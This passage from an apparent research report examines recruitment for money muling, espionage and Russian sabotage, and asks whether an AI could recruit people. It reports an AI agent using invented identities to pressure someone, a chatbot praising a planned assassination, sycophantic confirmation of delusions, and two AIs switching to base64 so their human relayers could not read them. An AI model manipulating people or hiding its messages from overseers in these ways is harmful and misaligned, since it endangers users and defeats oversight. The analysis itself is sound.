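Jeffreson and colleagues classed all nine interviewees as unwitting because they hadn't known that what they did was money muling. This mixes up several kinds of ignorance. A person may never have heard the term, may not know that the transfer is illegal, or may not know that the money comes from crime. Someone who doesn't know the law can still suspect that the money comes from crime.

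Many people don't know that these transfers are illegal. In a March 2024 poll of 2,233 people in the UK, 61% recognised that it was illegal to pass on money for someone they had met online, but only 41% recognised this when the person was a "money transfer agent" opening a new account on an employer's instructions. Only 18% identified all three of the poll's examples as illegal. A job title apparently makes the same kind of transfer look more respectable.

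Some of the nine still had reason to be suspicious. Claire forwarded two or three payments of about £15,000 for a friend of a friend and kept £2,000 each time. She never asked how her friend knew this person or where the money went. Rachel knew that sharing her bank details was risky, but she trusted her former colleague and needed money for her father's hospital care. Both women might belong nearer the middle of the FBI's scale, which uses "witting" for people who ignore warning signs, than the unwitting end.

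Ignoring a warning, however, doesn't by itself prove that someone suspected fraud. Kathryn carried on after her bank warned her, but she would hardly have borrowed £40,000 to put into the scheme if she had suspected it was a fraud. A support worker described a lonely victim of romance fraud who kept moving money after the bank had explained that this was assisting a crime. The person was still lonely, which had made them easy to recruit, but they could no longer say they didn't know. The support organisation stopped helping because it now saw them as an offender.

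Jamie, one of Kingston and colleagues' interviewees, was 15 when he started. He blamed his own greed and described spending the proceeds on Rolexes and nights out, which makes him sound like a witting mule. However, the report argues that even mules who realise something is wrong often don't grasp how serious it is.

### How people avoid finding out

*Deliberate ignorance* means choosing not to learn something that would be easy to find out and awkward to know. Claire may be an example, since one question to her friend could have made the £2,000 much harder to accept. But she was working several part-time jobs while supporting two children, and said she hadn't thought about it much. An outside observer can't tell whether someone avoided a question or never thought of it.

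The evidence is clearer for what people did afterwards. Simon, who had registered a fake company and sold its bank account to criminals, never looked at the letters he received from Companies House, the UK's register of companies. He later admitted that he was still too nervous to check his credit rating. Rich stuffed his letters into his bed, partly to hide them from his father, who had begun to suspect something. He may therefore have been more afraid of being found out than of learning what the letters said.

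Someone who avoids bad news after the event may not have avoided the truth before it. Neither study measured how often mules turned down a chance to learn where the money came from, and the 15 interviews across both studies are too few to give a reliable rate. An experiment could offer people a small paid task with a link to an explanation of its purpose, then compare how many open the link before and after accepting. If many people read the explanation when doing so can't lose them the job but skip it when it can, they are probably avoiding the answer.

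### "I didn't know" as a defence

Official campaigns may have made it easier for money mules who get caught to claim ignorance. In *The Money Mule*, Hulsse (2017) studied how police forces and anti-money-laundering bodies in Western countries had described mules since about 2005. They mostly presented mules as innocent people whom foreign criminals had tricked with fake jobs. Moneyval, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, called this a "naive image" because police and banks had seen many mules who fully understood what they were doing.

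Hulsse argues that portraying mules as innocent favours public awareness campaigns over harsh punishment. It also gives mules an incentive to appear innocent. Some support organisations can help only victims, so a person who admits having been suspicious may lose that help as well as face prosecution.

Bank staff told Jeffreson and colleagues that unwitting mules usually answer questions and provide screenshots of their conversations, while those they presume to be witting stay silent, change their story or have no evidence. This is plausible, but it isn't a reliable test. Harry hadn't understood what he was involved in, yet he was too ashamed to tell anyone when his account was closed. Others may stay silent because they are frightened, and a well-prepared criminal can produce screenshots.

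The studies themselves can't tell us how many claims of ignorance are true. The Home Office researchers excluded anyone who was still muling or facing prosecution, and thanked interviewees with a donation to charity instead of cash. Unwitting mules wanted to warn others, but witting ones had little to gain and could reasonably fear talking to a study that the government was paying for. Finding nine unwitting mules under these conditions says almost nothing about what share of all mules are unwitting. (Whether a court would accept that someone didn't know, or would treat them as wilfully blind, is a separate question.)

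### What would carry over to an AI requester?

AI agents should easily be able to use the same cover stories as human recruiters. Josh got his job without an interview, and Kathryn's recruiters could do everything through a website and WhatsApp. An AI agent could send the same messages and play every member of a group of colleagues who reassure the recruit. In the AISI incident, the AI agent used several invented identities to pressure one person.

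Workers on RentAHuman also face the anonymity that has long been normal in ghost work. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that these workers see a task's description but not the aim behind it. Low pay is also unlikely to put many people off. The money mules in Kingston and colleagues' study received between £25 and £250 per transfer, if they were paid at all. One man with impaired cognitive skills moved £20,000 in four transfers for a total of about £100 to £120, and lost his bank account and access to his benefits as a result.

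Personal trust is harder for an AI agent to reproduce. Only 10% of the activities in the Home Office survey came from someone the mule had not known beforehand. That figure may be too low for criminal muling, but an AI agent can't claim to have gone to school with someone, and few people would move £300,000 for it as an unpaid favour. It could still pay one person to ask their friends. Rich trusted the friend who introduced him, and would probably have trusted that friend just as much if the instructions had come from an AI.

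Threats may frighten a recruit less if the recruit thinks they come only from software. But a person who has sent a stranger their passport and address may assume a gang is behind the messages and be just as afraid. No study has tested this. The advice that stopped Josh should work in either case, because his parents only needed to hear about the transfer to see that something was wrong.

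## How do intelligence services recruit people to act for them?

Criminals who recruit money mules usually want access to a bank account quickly. Intelligence services have traditionally wanted people with access to secrets who will hand them over for years, and their officers can spend months on a single recruit. Since 2022, Russia's services have also hired people in Europe for single acts of arson or vandalism, sometimes after a short exchange of messages. As far as anyone knows, the recruiters in all these cases were people, not AI systems.

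### The recruitment cycle

In intelligence work, an *agent* is the person a service recruits, and a *case officer* is the employee who recruits and directs the agent. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides a case officer's work into six steps.

Suppose an intelligence service wants to know a foreign ministry's plans for trade talks. A case officer first *spots* someone who might help, such as a clerk at the ministry. The officer then *assesses* the clerk by finding out whether they can get the right papers and what they want or worry about. Next, the officer *develops* the relationship by getting to know the clerk better and testing whether they will do something small. A classic request is for an internal telephone directory, which is not public but hardly seems worth protecting.

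The officer waits until this point to attempt *recruitment*. If the clerk agrees, the officer begins *training and handling*, meeting the clerk to set tasks and collect the results. The cycle *ends* when the officer passes the clerk on to a colleague or breaks off contact.

The clerk has therefore given something away before anyone asks them to spy. Bandura described a similar progression in people who become cruel by small steps, but in recruitment the recruiter plans the steps in advance.

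### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

According to Burkett, CIA case officers usually explain why people spy with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego.

Money is an obvious motive for spying. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989. In the first 32 years, 47% of the spies said they did it for money, compared with 74% of those exposed in the 1980s. But the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, ended its advice to recruiters with a warning, in capital letters, not to try to buy people.

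Ideology motivated Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary for it. Compromise means blackmail or other coercion. CIA training discourages it because people who spy under threat tend to be resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. Ego covers the wish for recognition or revenge, for instance in a military officer who missed a promotion. The E can also stand for excitement, though Burkett thinks this wears off quickly because a spy's life is mostly dull.

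Burkett's main objection to MICE is that it may explain why people start spying but not why they continue for decades. He also thinks it encourages case officers to look for weaknesses and use them to control people. An officer who believes an agent only wants money may threaten to stop paying, and so make a committed agent feel like hired help.

### What Aldrich Ames asked for and what his handler offered

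In 1985, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell information about suspected double agents for $50,000. He wanted to avoid bankruptcy and meant to do this only once.

Victor Cherkashin, the Soviet embassy's head of counterintelligence for the KGB (the state security service), paid Ames the money. He then told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his security, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who could inform on him. Ames took out some paper, wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union, and said, "Just make sure these people don't find anything out about me."

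Ames said he spied for money, but Cherkashin, his recruiter, exploited his fear of getting caught and gave him a way to see the betrayal as self-defence. Sykes and Matza described delinquents who extended accepted exceptions such as self-defence to cover their own acts. In Ames's case, the recruiter supplied that justification.

Cherkashin's account of the conversation is good evidence of what he tried, but weaker evidence of what motivated Ames. It comes from his memoir, and a retired spy handler has reason to exaggerate his own skill. Money also remained important, since Ames went on to earn an estimated $2.7 million from Moscow.

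### Burkett's alternative, RASCLS

Burkett would replace MICE with six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to agree.

| Principle | Why it works | What a target might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel obliged to return a favour | Help with a visa, followed later by a request |
| Authority | People defer to those who seem powerful or expert | Hints about important backers |
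| Scarcity | An offer seems more valuable if it may disappear | Pressure to decide before superiors end the contact |
| Commitment and consistency | People want to act in line with what they have already said or done | A telephone directory first, then a confidential paper |
| Liking | People agree more readily with those who resemble and praise them | Shared hobbies and a great deal of flattery |
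| Social proof | People look to others to see what is normal | Stories about others who have done the same |

Some of these principles also fit the money mule cases. The fake colleagues who reassured Kathryn, for instance, provided social proof.

Burkett argues that RASCLS is better founded than MICE because it draws on decades of experiments. But his article doesn't test whether officers who use it recruit more people or keep them for longer. He applies it to famous spies in hindsight, and its six principles are so broad that they could describe almost any working relationship. For example, the Soviet officer Pyotr Popov sold secrets to support a wife and a mistress. Burkett adds that the case officer reminded Popov of his older brother. Both may have motivated Popov, but nothing in the case shows which mattered more.

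### From cultivating spies to hiring strangers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers who had worked under diplomatic cover. The Moscow Times (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, says the expulsions forced Russia's military intelligence agency (the GRU) and its Federal Security Service (the FSB) to turn to criminals, migrants and unemployed people who would carry out surveillance, arson or vandalism for small payments. Recruiters from the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation that had signed up fighters in poor parts of Russia, now looked for Europeans who were short of money.

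A *low-level agent* is an untrained person whom an intelligence service hires for one or a few cheap, deniable acts. The early steps of the recruitment cycle are still recognisable but take much less effort. Euronews (2025) reports that operatives spot potential recruits by watching public Telegram channels full of pro-Russian content and conspiracy theories for people who regularly respond to the posts.

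Assessment can be just as brief. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a January 2026 report from a British defence think tank, describes undercover conversations in which recruiters asked only for a passport copy or basic personal details. They verified nothing, then offered a list of tasks to choose from. Recruiters who put so little effort into each person can accept that most will refuse or fail.

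Intelligence officers can leave recruiting to others. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* identifies a Cuban-born dance instructor in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. Russia was still using this method in October 2026, when *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) described how it outsources its operations in Europe.

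### Who the low-level agents are

Bart Schuurman of Leiden University built a dataset of 145 low-level agents involved in Russian operations in Europe between 2022 and 2025. His study, *Russia's low-level agents*, combines statistics about these people with social network analysis, which maps who dealt with whom.

*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) covers 145 agents. Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. More than a third of the agents took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries. The networks were hierarchical and compartmentalised. Intelligence officers worked through handlers and intermediaries, which made it easier for Russia to deny involvement, but the officers sometimes carelessly left direct links.

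These figures bear on a dispute about the popular term "disposable agents". Schuurman used it in an earlier version of the study, *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), which covered 127 people. *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (Riehle, 2026) argues for abandoning the term. Riehle points out that Soviet services also recruited untrained people, but gave harder tasks and some training to those who did well. One was Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home, where he became a linguist for US Army counterintelligence. Riehle worries that people who see today's recruits as disposable will overlook any who are making similar progress.

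The rate of reuse supports Riehle's objection to the word, but it doesn't show that Russia plans to develop these people into long-term spies. An intelligence service has an obvious reason to go back to someone who has already proved willing to burn down a warehouse.

#### Counting the incidents

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a second dataset. Their first count, reported by UNITED24 Media, was 110 Russian-linked incidents in Europe up to July 2025. Of these, 89 succeeded and authorities foiled 21. By February 2026, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) had raised the total to 151. Poland had the most, with 31, followed by France with 20.

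Only 12 of the 41 additional incidents took place in the second half of 2025 or early 2026. The other 29 were older cases that had since come to light. Counts for the most recent months will therefore always be too low, and a drop in them doesn't necessarily mean that sabotage has declined.

The totals also depend heavily on what researchers count and how sure they need to be that Russia was responsible. RUSI quotes another think tank's figure of 34 cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2024. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but rarely identified who was behind them.

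ICCT also has data on 172 perpetrators. About 95% were ordinary citizens with no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and 44 had a criminal record. About half travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards. Some 90% worked with at least one other person. Only 25 were 21 or younger, so the teenagers in Kharkiv are not typical of this group. The data cover attacks on countries that support Ukraine, not recruitment inside Ukraine.

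Both datasets include only people who have been identified, usually because they were caught. They probably omit skilled saboteurs who escaped and people who ignored an offer. Many people probably appear in both datasets, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The datasets describe the low-level agents who get caught fairly well, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the people Russia approaches accept.

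### What "Privet Bot" told a recruit

In July 2024, journalists from several countries wrote to a Telegram account named Privet Bot ("privet" is Russian for "hi"), posing as a man they had invented. Their character, Valeri Ivanov, was a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor and wanted extra money. OCCRP published the exchange in *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024).

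The account had advertised at least eight times in a year on Grey Zone, a Wagner-linked Telegram channel with about 550,000 subscribers. One advertisement showed footage of fires that sympathisers had supposedly set in Romania, with the message "there are more of you". The footage came from earlier, unrelated accidents, so the recruiters had faked the kind of social proof that Burkett describes.

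When Ivanov opened the chat, he saw menus for choosing his language and country. A welcome message then called him "my friend", said they had a lot in common, and talked about standing up together to manipulative politicians. Ivanov replied by asking if he could earn some money.

The recruiter asked Ivanov for his name, date and place of birth, and proof of identity, then about his military experience and whether he had ever killed anyone. Pay started at $10,000 per mission. The recruiter offered a choice between burning military vehicles and committing murder, and asked Ivanov to confirm that he understood how serious this was. The recruiter told him to start by practising with a petrol bomb and sending a video. When Ivanov asked for the address of a possible target, the recruiter told him to find one himself.

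The recruiters who hired Linda and Josh as money mules disguised the crime as a job, but Privet Bot's recruiter made the violence plain within minutes, so nobody who accepted could later claim to have expected a delivery job. Such openness may put off most people, but it also saves the recruiter from spending time on them. An Estonian security expert told the journalists that recruiting saboteurs through social media was like "trash fishing", with a very low success rate and hardly any cost.

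The exchange contained almost no political persuasion. The welcome message offered Ivanov a worthy cause, but he didn't take it up and the recruiter didn't press it. OCCRP concluded that the recruiter either assumed Ivanov was pro-Russian or didn't think his views mattered.

Officials from four security agencies said the conversation closely resembled real cases they had seen. But because Ivanov was fictional and the journalists ended the exchange before he did anything, it shows what a recruiter offers but not what persuades people to accept.

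### Was a person or a program writing?

OCCRP judged that a real person appeared to be writing most of the messages, despite the account's name. Telegram uses the word "bot" for any account with some automated features, such as a language menu. Here the menus and welcome message were automatic, while the other messages were brisk, occasionally rude, and often included smiley faces.

Style alone can't show whether a human was behind the account, because a language model could have written such messages in 2024. A later court case offers better evidence. The same account gave instructions to Dylan Earl, a British man who organised an arson attack in London, and told him afterwards that the next fire would need proper approval, with the time and place agreed in advance. The judge also saw signs that the Russian accounts could tell when Earl was exaggerating. Together, these points make it very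 likely that a human was in charge, though neither proves that a human was typing.

RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* describes a similar arrangement, in which a recruitment video sends viewers to an automated Telegram account. Software can already handle the first contact with candidates, and SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) considers how AI might be used in the rest of the recruitment cycle.

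### What Dylan Earl and his recruits knew

Earl was a 20-year-old cocaine dealer from Leicester. In June 2023 he joined a Wagner chat group on Telegram and was soon in contact with Privet Bot and another account called Lucky Strike. On the night of 20 March 2024, men he had hired through a chain of acquaintances set fire to a warehouse in east London used by companies that sent humanitarian aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage. Nobody was hurt, although there were flats five metres away.

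Earl then planned attacks on a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, and the kidnapping of their owner, a Russian dissident. Police arrested him in April, before he could carry out these plans. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* states that Earl and his recruit, Jake Reeves, were the first people prosecuted under the UK's National Security Act 2023.

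The judge's sentencing remarks, in Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), set out what each person knew.

| Person | What they knew at the time of the fire | How they or the court explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Earl, 20 | That the fire was for Wagner and against Ukraine | Said he had been groomed; the judge found greed |
| Reeves, 22 | That it was arson, supposedly against a "bad person" | Wanted money for ketamine |
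| Nii Mensah, 21 | That it was arson | Was off work with an injured leg; said Reeves had offered £20,000 |
| Jakeem Rose, 21 | That it was arson | May have agreed on impulse, according to the judge |
| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | That it was arson | Was effectively homeless |
| The driver | Not shown to have known; the jury acquitted him of knowing involvement | No explanation needed |
| Ashton Evans, 19, not at the fire | That an attack was coming | Said he was stringing Earl along to get a refund for poor-quality drugs |

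Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena did not know the purpose of the fire, but they all knew they were helping to burn down a building. Their ignorance was very different from that of a teenager who photographs a street thinking it is part of a game, though both count as unwitting. The judge compared the arsonists to a burglar who steals a locked case without knowing, or much caring, what is inside.

The phrase "bad person" is a denial of the victim, and Reeves said that someone online supplied it to him before the fire. But he said this to a probation officer while awaiting sentence, when it was in his interest to have had a reason.

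Messages sent before an arrest are harder to tailor to a court. When Earl tried to hire Evans for the Mayfair attack, he pointed out that there were homes above the shop. He wrote that "there's no need to hurt anyone" but admitted that "it's always a risk". This is a rare record of somebody playing down the harm before a planned crime. Earl may have written it to win over Evans, who had his own doubts, so it doesn't prove that Earl needed the excuse himself. The judge concluded that Earl had recognised the danger and that it hadn't put him off.

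#### Why the truth didn't stop them

Reeves and Mensah did not know at first that they were working for Wagner, but neither left when he found out. Reeves learned of it after the fire. He boasted about it to a friend, continued to plot with Earl and approached Mensah about the Mayfair attack. Mensah, who also knew by then, was willing to consider it.

Money helps explain this, partly because the men hadn't been paid. Earl's contacts thought the arson was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. According to LBC, the court heard that the men who carried out the attack were "amateurs" drawn by money that never came. Reeves and Mensah chased payment for weeks, and the judge accepted that Reeves may have discussed the second plot in the hope of getting paid for the first. RUSI sees the failure to pay recruits as evidence of how little their handlers value them, but in this case the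 debt may also have given a recruit a reason to stay in touch.

### Who knew, who suspected and who was deceived?

Beyond the Earl case, the people who knew they were working for Russian intelligence are the easiest to identify. ICCT found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 of the 172 perpetrators it studied, and all but one of those 26 knew. Some had approached the Russians on their own initiative. Dieter S., who planned attacks in Germany, had fought in a pro-Russian militia a decade earlier and was still in contact with his former commander.

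RUSI's report mentions Ukrainians who didn't know the true nature of their tasks. ICCT describes young refugees without a stable income whom recruiters lured under false pretences, often without revealing who the client was. Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026), which covers an investigation by European public broadcasters, likewise reports that recruits receive individual tasks and often don't fully know whom they are working for.

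Some people were deceived about who they were working for but fully agreed with what they thought was the purpose. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers went to a white supremacist Telegram group and offered a bounty for attacking the same house, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Anyone who accepted out of racism would have had a strong ideological motive, but not a pro-Russian one.

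People who suspected something and carried on are the hardest to find in the records, because a court may establish what someone knew but is unlikely to learn of a passing doubt they never mentioned. A source in a German security agency told OCCRP that low-level agents often don't know whether they work for organised crime or a secret service. Someone in that position might suspect Russia, decide that their employers are ordinary criminals and feel no need to ask. RFE/RL describes recruits as "usually" unwitting, but none of the datasets or reports gives a reliable share for each group.

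### Is it "money, not ideology"?

Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) states the common view that "Money, not ideology, recruits disposable agents." RUSI's report, based largely on a workshop with police, researchers and journalists in Warsaw, also gives money as the main motive. Its figure that money is the primary driver in about 95% of Polish cases is one former Polish intelligence officer's estimate, which is informed but hard to check.

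Reported payments range from a few dollars for graffiti to $400 for installing a camera and $10,000 for murder. Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius was promised €10,000 and received a used car. These sums suggest that many recruits are poor or badly informed about the risks, since few people with other options would knowingly risk years in prison for so little.

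ICCT's larger dataset also supports the view that money matters most. ICCT reports that payment motivated all but one of the perpetrators, even those who sympathised with Russia. But it also says that 26 "believers" acted out of conviction, and that most, but not all, of them were willing to take money. Both statements can be roughly true only if many people had more than one motive, in which case "money, not ideology" is too simple for at least 15% of the perpetrators.

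Earl's case shows how hard it is to assign a single motive. ICCT counts him and his group among the believers. The judge, who had read his messages, found that he was driven by "simple and ugly greed" and that his praise for Russia may have been role play. She also noted that he believed he was involved in something significant and had thrown himself into it. He was already making good money from cocaine, so he may also have been drawn by an excitement and sense of importance that drug dealing didn't give him. The court accepted that the rest of the group hadn't known about the Russian connection when they started the fire, so they can hardly have done it for Russia.

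There are signs of the other MICE motives too. The judge thought Earl's experience of bullying and isolation might explain why the Russian accounts attracted him. Evans named a social media profile after a notorious Russian hitman on the day of the fire, which seems to reflect excitement more than a wish for money.

Loyalty, which MICE leaves out, may be more common than either. Reeves and Mensah knew each other from college, and ICCT found that friends played a crucial part in recruiting young people. Many Ukrainian refugees from Russian-occupied territory heard from someone they had known before the war, who had stayed behind and now worked for the GRU. A refugee may accept money from such a person and still act mainly out of loyalty.

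Ideology could also matter more than it appears to, because of where recruiters look. A terrorism expert cited by Euronews (2025) says that most low-level agents come to recruiters' attention through Russia-friendly Telegram channels. If so, many are already sympathetic to Russia before anyone offers them money. Money might then decide which sympathisers act, while people with no sympathy for Russia never see the offer. To separate the influence of money from that of ideology, researchers would need to know about the channel members who turned the money down.

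Court cases may also exaggerate the role of money. The judge treated Earl's offence as less grave because she discounted his ideological statements, so a defendant who acted out of support for Russia has good reason to claim he only wanted the money. Investigators can also prove payments more easily than beliefs.

Even so, money is probably enough to explain many of the simplest jobs. Burkett's criticism of MICE was that a need for cash can't sustain a spy through decades of deception, but that doesn't apply to someone who sprays graffiti for one evening. Money explains less about people like Reeves, who learned who the first attack was for and wasn't paid, but still went on to plan a second.

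## Can an AI win people over by flattery, attachment or a sense of purpose?

Recruits don't act only for money, and an AI system may have none to offer. It could still try to win people over by praising them, keeping them company or giving them a cause. Experiments show that a short chat with an AI can get people to donate to charity or sign a petition. Some people have gone much further after talking to a chatbot, but in most known cases the chatbot encouraged a plan they already had.

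### What a ten-minute chat can do

The best evidence that AI conversation changes behaviour, and not only opinions, comes from a fundraising experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. They randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text chat with the AI or a canvasser, or to a chat with an AI about something unrelated. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

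The fundraising chats typically lasted ten minutes. People gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than people who had the unrelated chat. The claim that AI raises three times as much as professionals comes from these figures. That ratio is uncertain because only 341 people had the unrelated chat, and the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 12 pence. The gap of about 15 pence between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain.

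The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the result doesn't show whether people will do a favour for something they know is an AI. The canvassers also had to type each message from scratch, which the researchers acknowledge may have slowed them down.

Speed accounts for much of the AI's advantage in the same team's experiments on political opinions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite competitive debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. Opinions moved more in conversations that contained more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. An AI with a dishonest purpose might therefore lose little persuasiveness by making things up.

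Getting people to act may work differently from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Telling the AI to fill the chat with facts changed opinions the most, but in the second experiment it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies tested. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

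In one task in the first experiment, which was more like work, participants could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

### How far is a donation from an errand?

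Giving away part of a £1 bonus takes a few seconds, uses money the person only received that day, and helps children. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes. Photographing an office building takes an hour or two. Opening a bank account for a stranger also means breaking a rule and risking real trouble, and nobody can feel charitable about it.

They also paid participants to take part in the conversation, whereas most people who get a message from a stranger can delete it. Even a willing audience may not give more after talking to an AI. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues described earlier, people donated about the same amount whether they had talked to a chatbot, another person or nobody. The AI in the fundraising contest had explicit instructions to win donations, which may explain the different results, though the two studies weren't designed for comparison.

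The effect also didn't last. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1, and the earlier conversations with the AI or a canvasser made no detectable difference to what they donated. That would be a serious problem for a recruiter who needs someone to keep secrets for years, but it would hardly matter for an immediate task such as getting a photograph the same day.

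### Flattery: agreeing with what people already think

*Sycophancy* is a tendency of AI models to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to training on human feedback, which can reward a model for pleasing people in the short term.

Unlike a human recruiter, a chatbot can flatter people without any aim of getting something from them. Suppose the student considering the $40 offer tells a chatbot that they are a good judge of character and that the customer seems honest. A sycophantic chatbot agrees on both points, and the student mistakes this repetition of their own view for a second opinion.

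Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that includes two Anthropic researchers, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They found that about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. This most often happened through sycophantic agreement. Claude told some users that imagined surveillance plots were real, and told others that they were prophets. The users had usually raised the idea themselves and kept asking Claude to confirm it.

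The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that users had taken on a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100 (0.048%) and acted against their own values in about one in 5,600 (0.018%). Some users, for example, sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

These rates are probably too low, since someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so. They are also rates per conversation, so they don't measure what share of people this happens to. The classifier is fairly rough too, since it came within one level of a human rater's judgement more than 95% of the time but on a scale with only four levels. The researchers also filtered out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often chatbots encourage crime.

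The conversations that came closest to an AI giving orders were about romance. Some users repeatedly asked what to say, and Claude gave them complete messages along with instructions such as how many hours to wait before sending the next one. The users seem to have followed these instructions closely, but they did so to pursue a relationship they wanted.

An AI agent could also use flattery to pursue a goal. The petition experiments included a strategy called identity labelling, in which the AI encourages people to see themselves as the kind of person who acts. Every strategy worked, and three worked better than identity labelling, so the results give little reason to think that appealing to someone's self-image is especially effective.

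Friendliness may make the problem worse. *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) cites Oxford Internet Institute research in which warmer-sounding models made more factual errors. These models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable.

### Attachment: what a chatbot told Jaswant Singh Chail

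On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot he called Sarai.

Gizmodo reported that he was sentenced to nine years and that his chatbot girlfriend had encouraged him. It added that, according to prosecutors, he hadn't decided to act until he shared his thoughts with the chatbot. The judge's account in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) makes this hard to believe. The table lists the judge's dates and, in quotation marks, two of the chatbot's replies that Krook reports.

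| Date in 2021 | What Chail did or told the chatbot | How the chatbot replied |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Formed the plan and applied for police and military jobs, partly to get near the royal family | He had not yet joined the app |
| 9 November | Bought the crossbow | He had not yet joined the app |
| 5 December | Said he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him | "I'm impressed" |
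| 11 December | Said he would probably die | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live |
| 17 December | Said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | "That's very wise" |
| 22 December | Asked if he could act earlier than planned | It reassured him that this would be all right |
| 24 December | Said he would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death |

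Chail had a motive, a target and a weapon before he opened the app, but the chatbot may still have made a difference. One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. Chail said that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive, so his attachment probably made him less afraid of dying.

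The same attachment seems to have helped stop him. Chail told police that while he was hiding in the grounds, he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, so he came out and approached the officers. Hilliard accepted this explanation, although a defendant has an obvious reason to say he changed his mind.

This case is a weak basis for generalising. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day. Chail also believed that Sarai was the same person as a female voice he had heard since childhood, so the app gave a new form to an existing attachment.

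Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations with at least a moderate risk of harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This doesn't prove that attachment caused the harm. Attached users may have been lonelier or more distressed to begin with, and they are also more likely to come back and tell the chatbot what happened.

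### Purpose: people who take on projects with a chatbot

From about May 2025, many ChatGPT users announced on Reddit that their AI had "awakened", typically in April. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of such accounts, if not thousands. The *personas*, or characters that the chatbots took on in conversation, had so much in common that Lopez named them "Spiral Personas", after a symbol they used repeatedly.

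Many users went on to work on projects with their persona. Some spread prompts that would bring out similar personas in other people's chats, or saved files so that a persona could continue on another company's model. Others founded online communities, published manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that such projects developed in about 30% of cases, which it describes as high given the effort involved. The figure covers only people who had already developed one of these personas, so it doesn't measure how common such projects are among chatbot users in general.

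Unlike Chail, some of these people were clearly doing jobs for an AI. They posted text it had written, or copied and pasted messages between two AIs. One user joked that "We are being used as copy and paste bots". In one exchange, the two AIs switched to base64, an encoding people can't read without converting it. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. The decoded messages included a commitment to non-violence.

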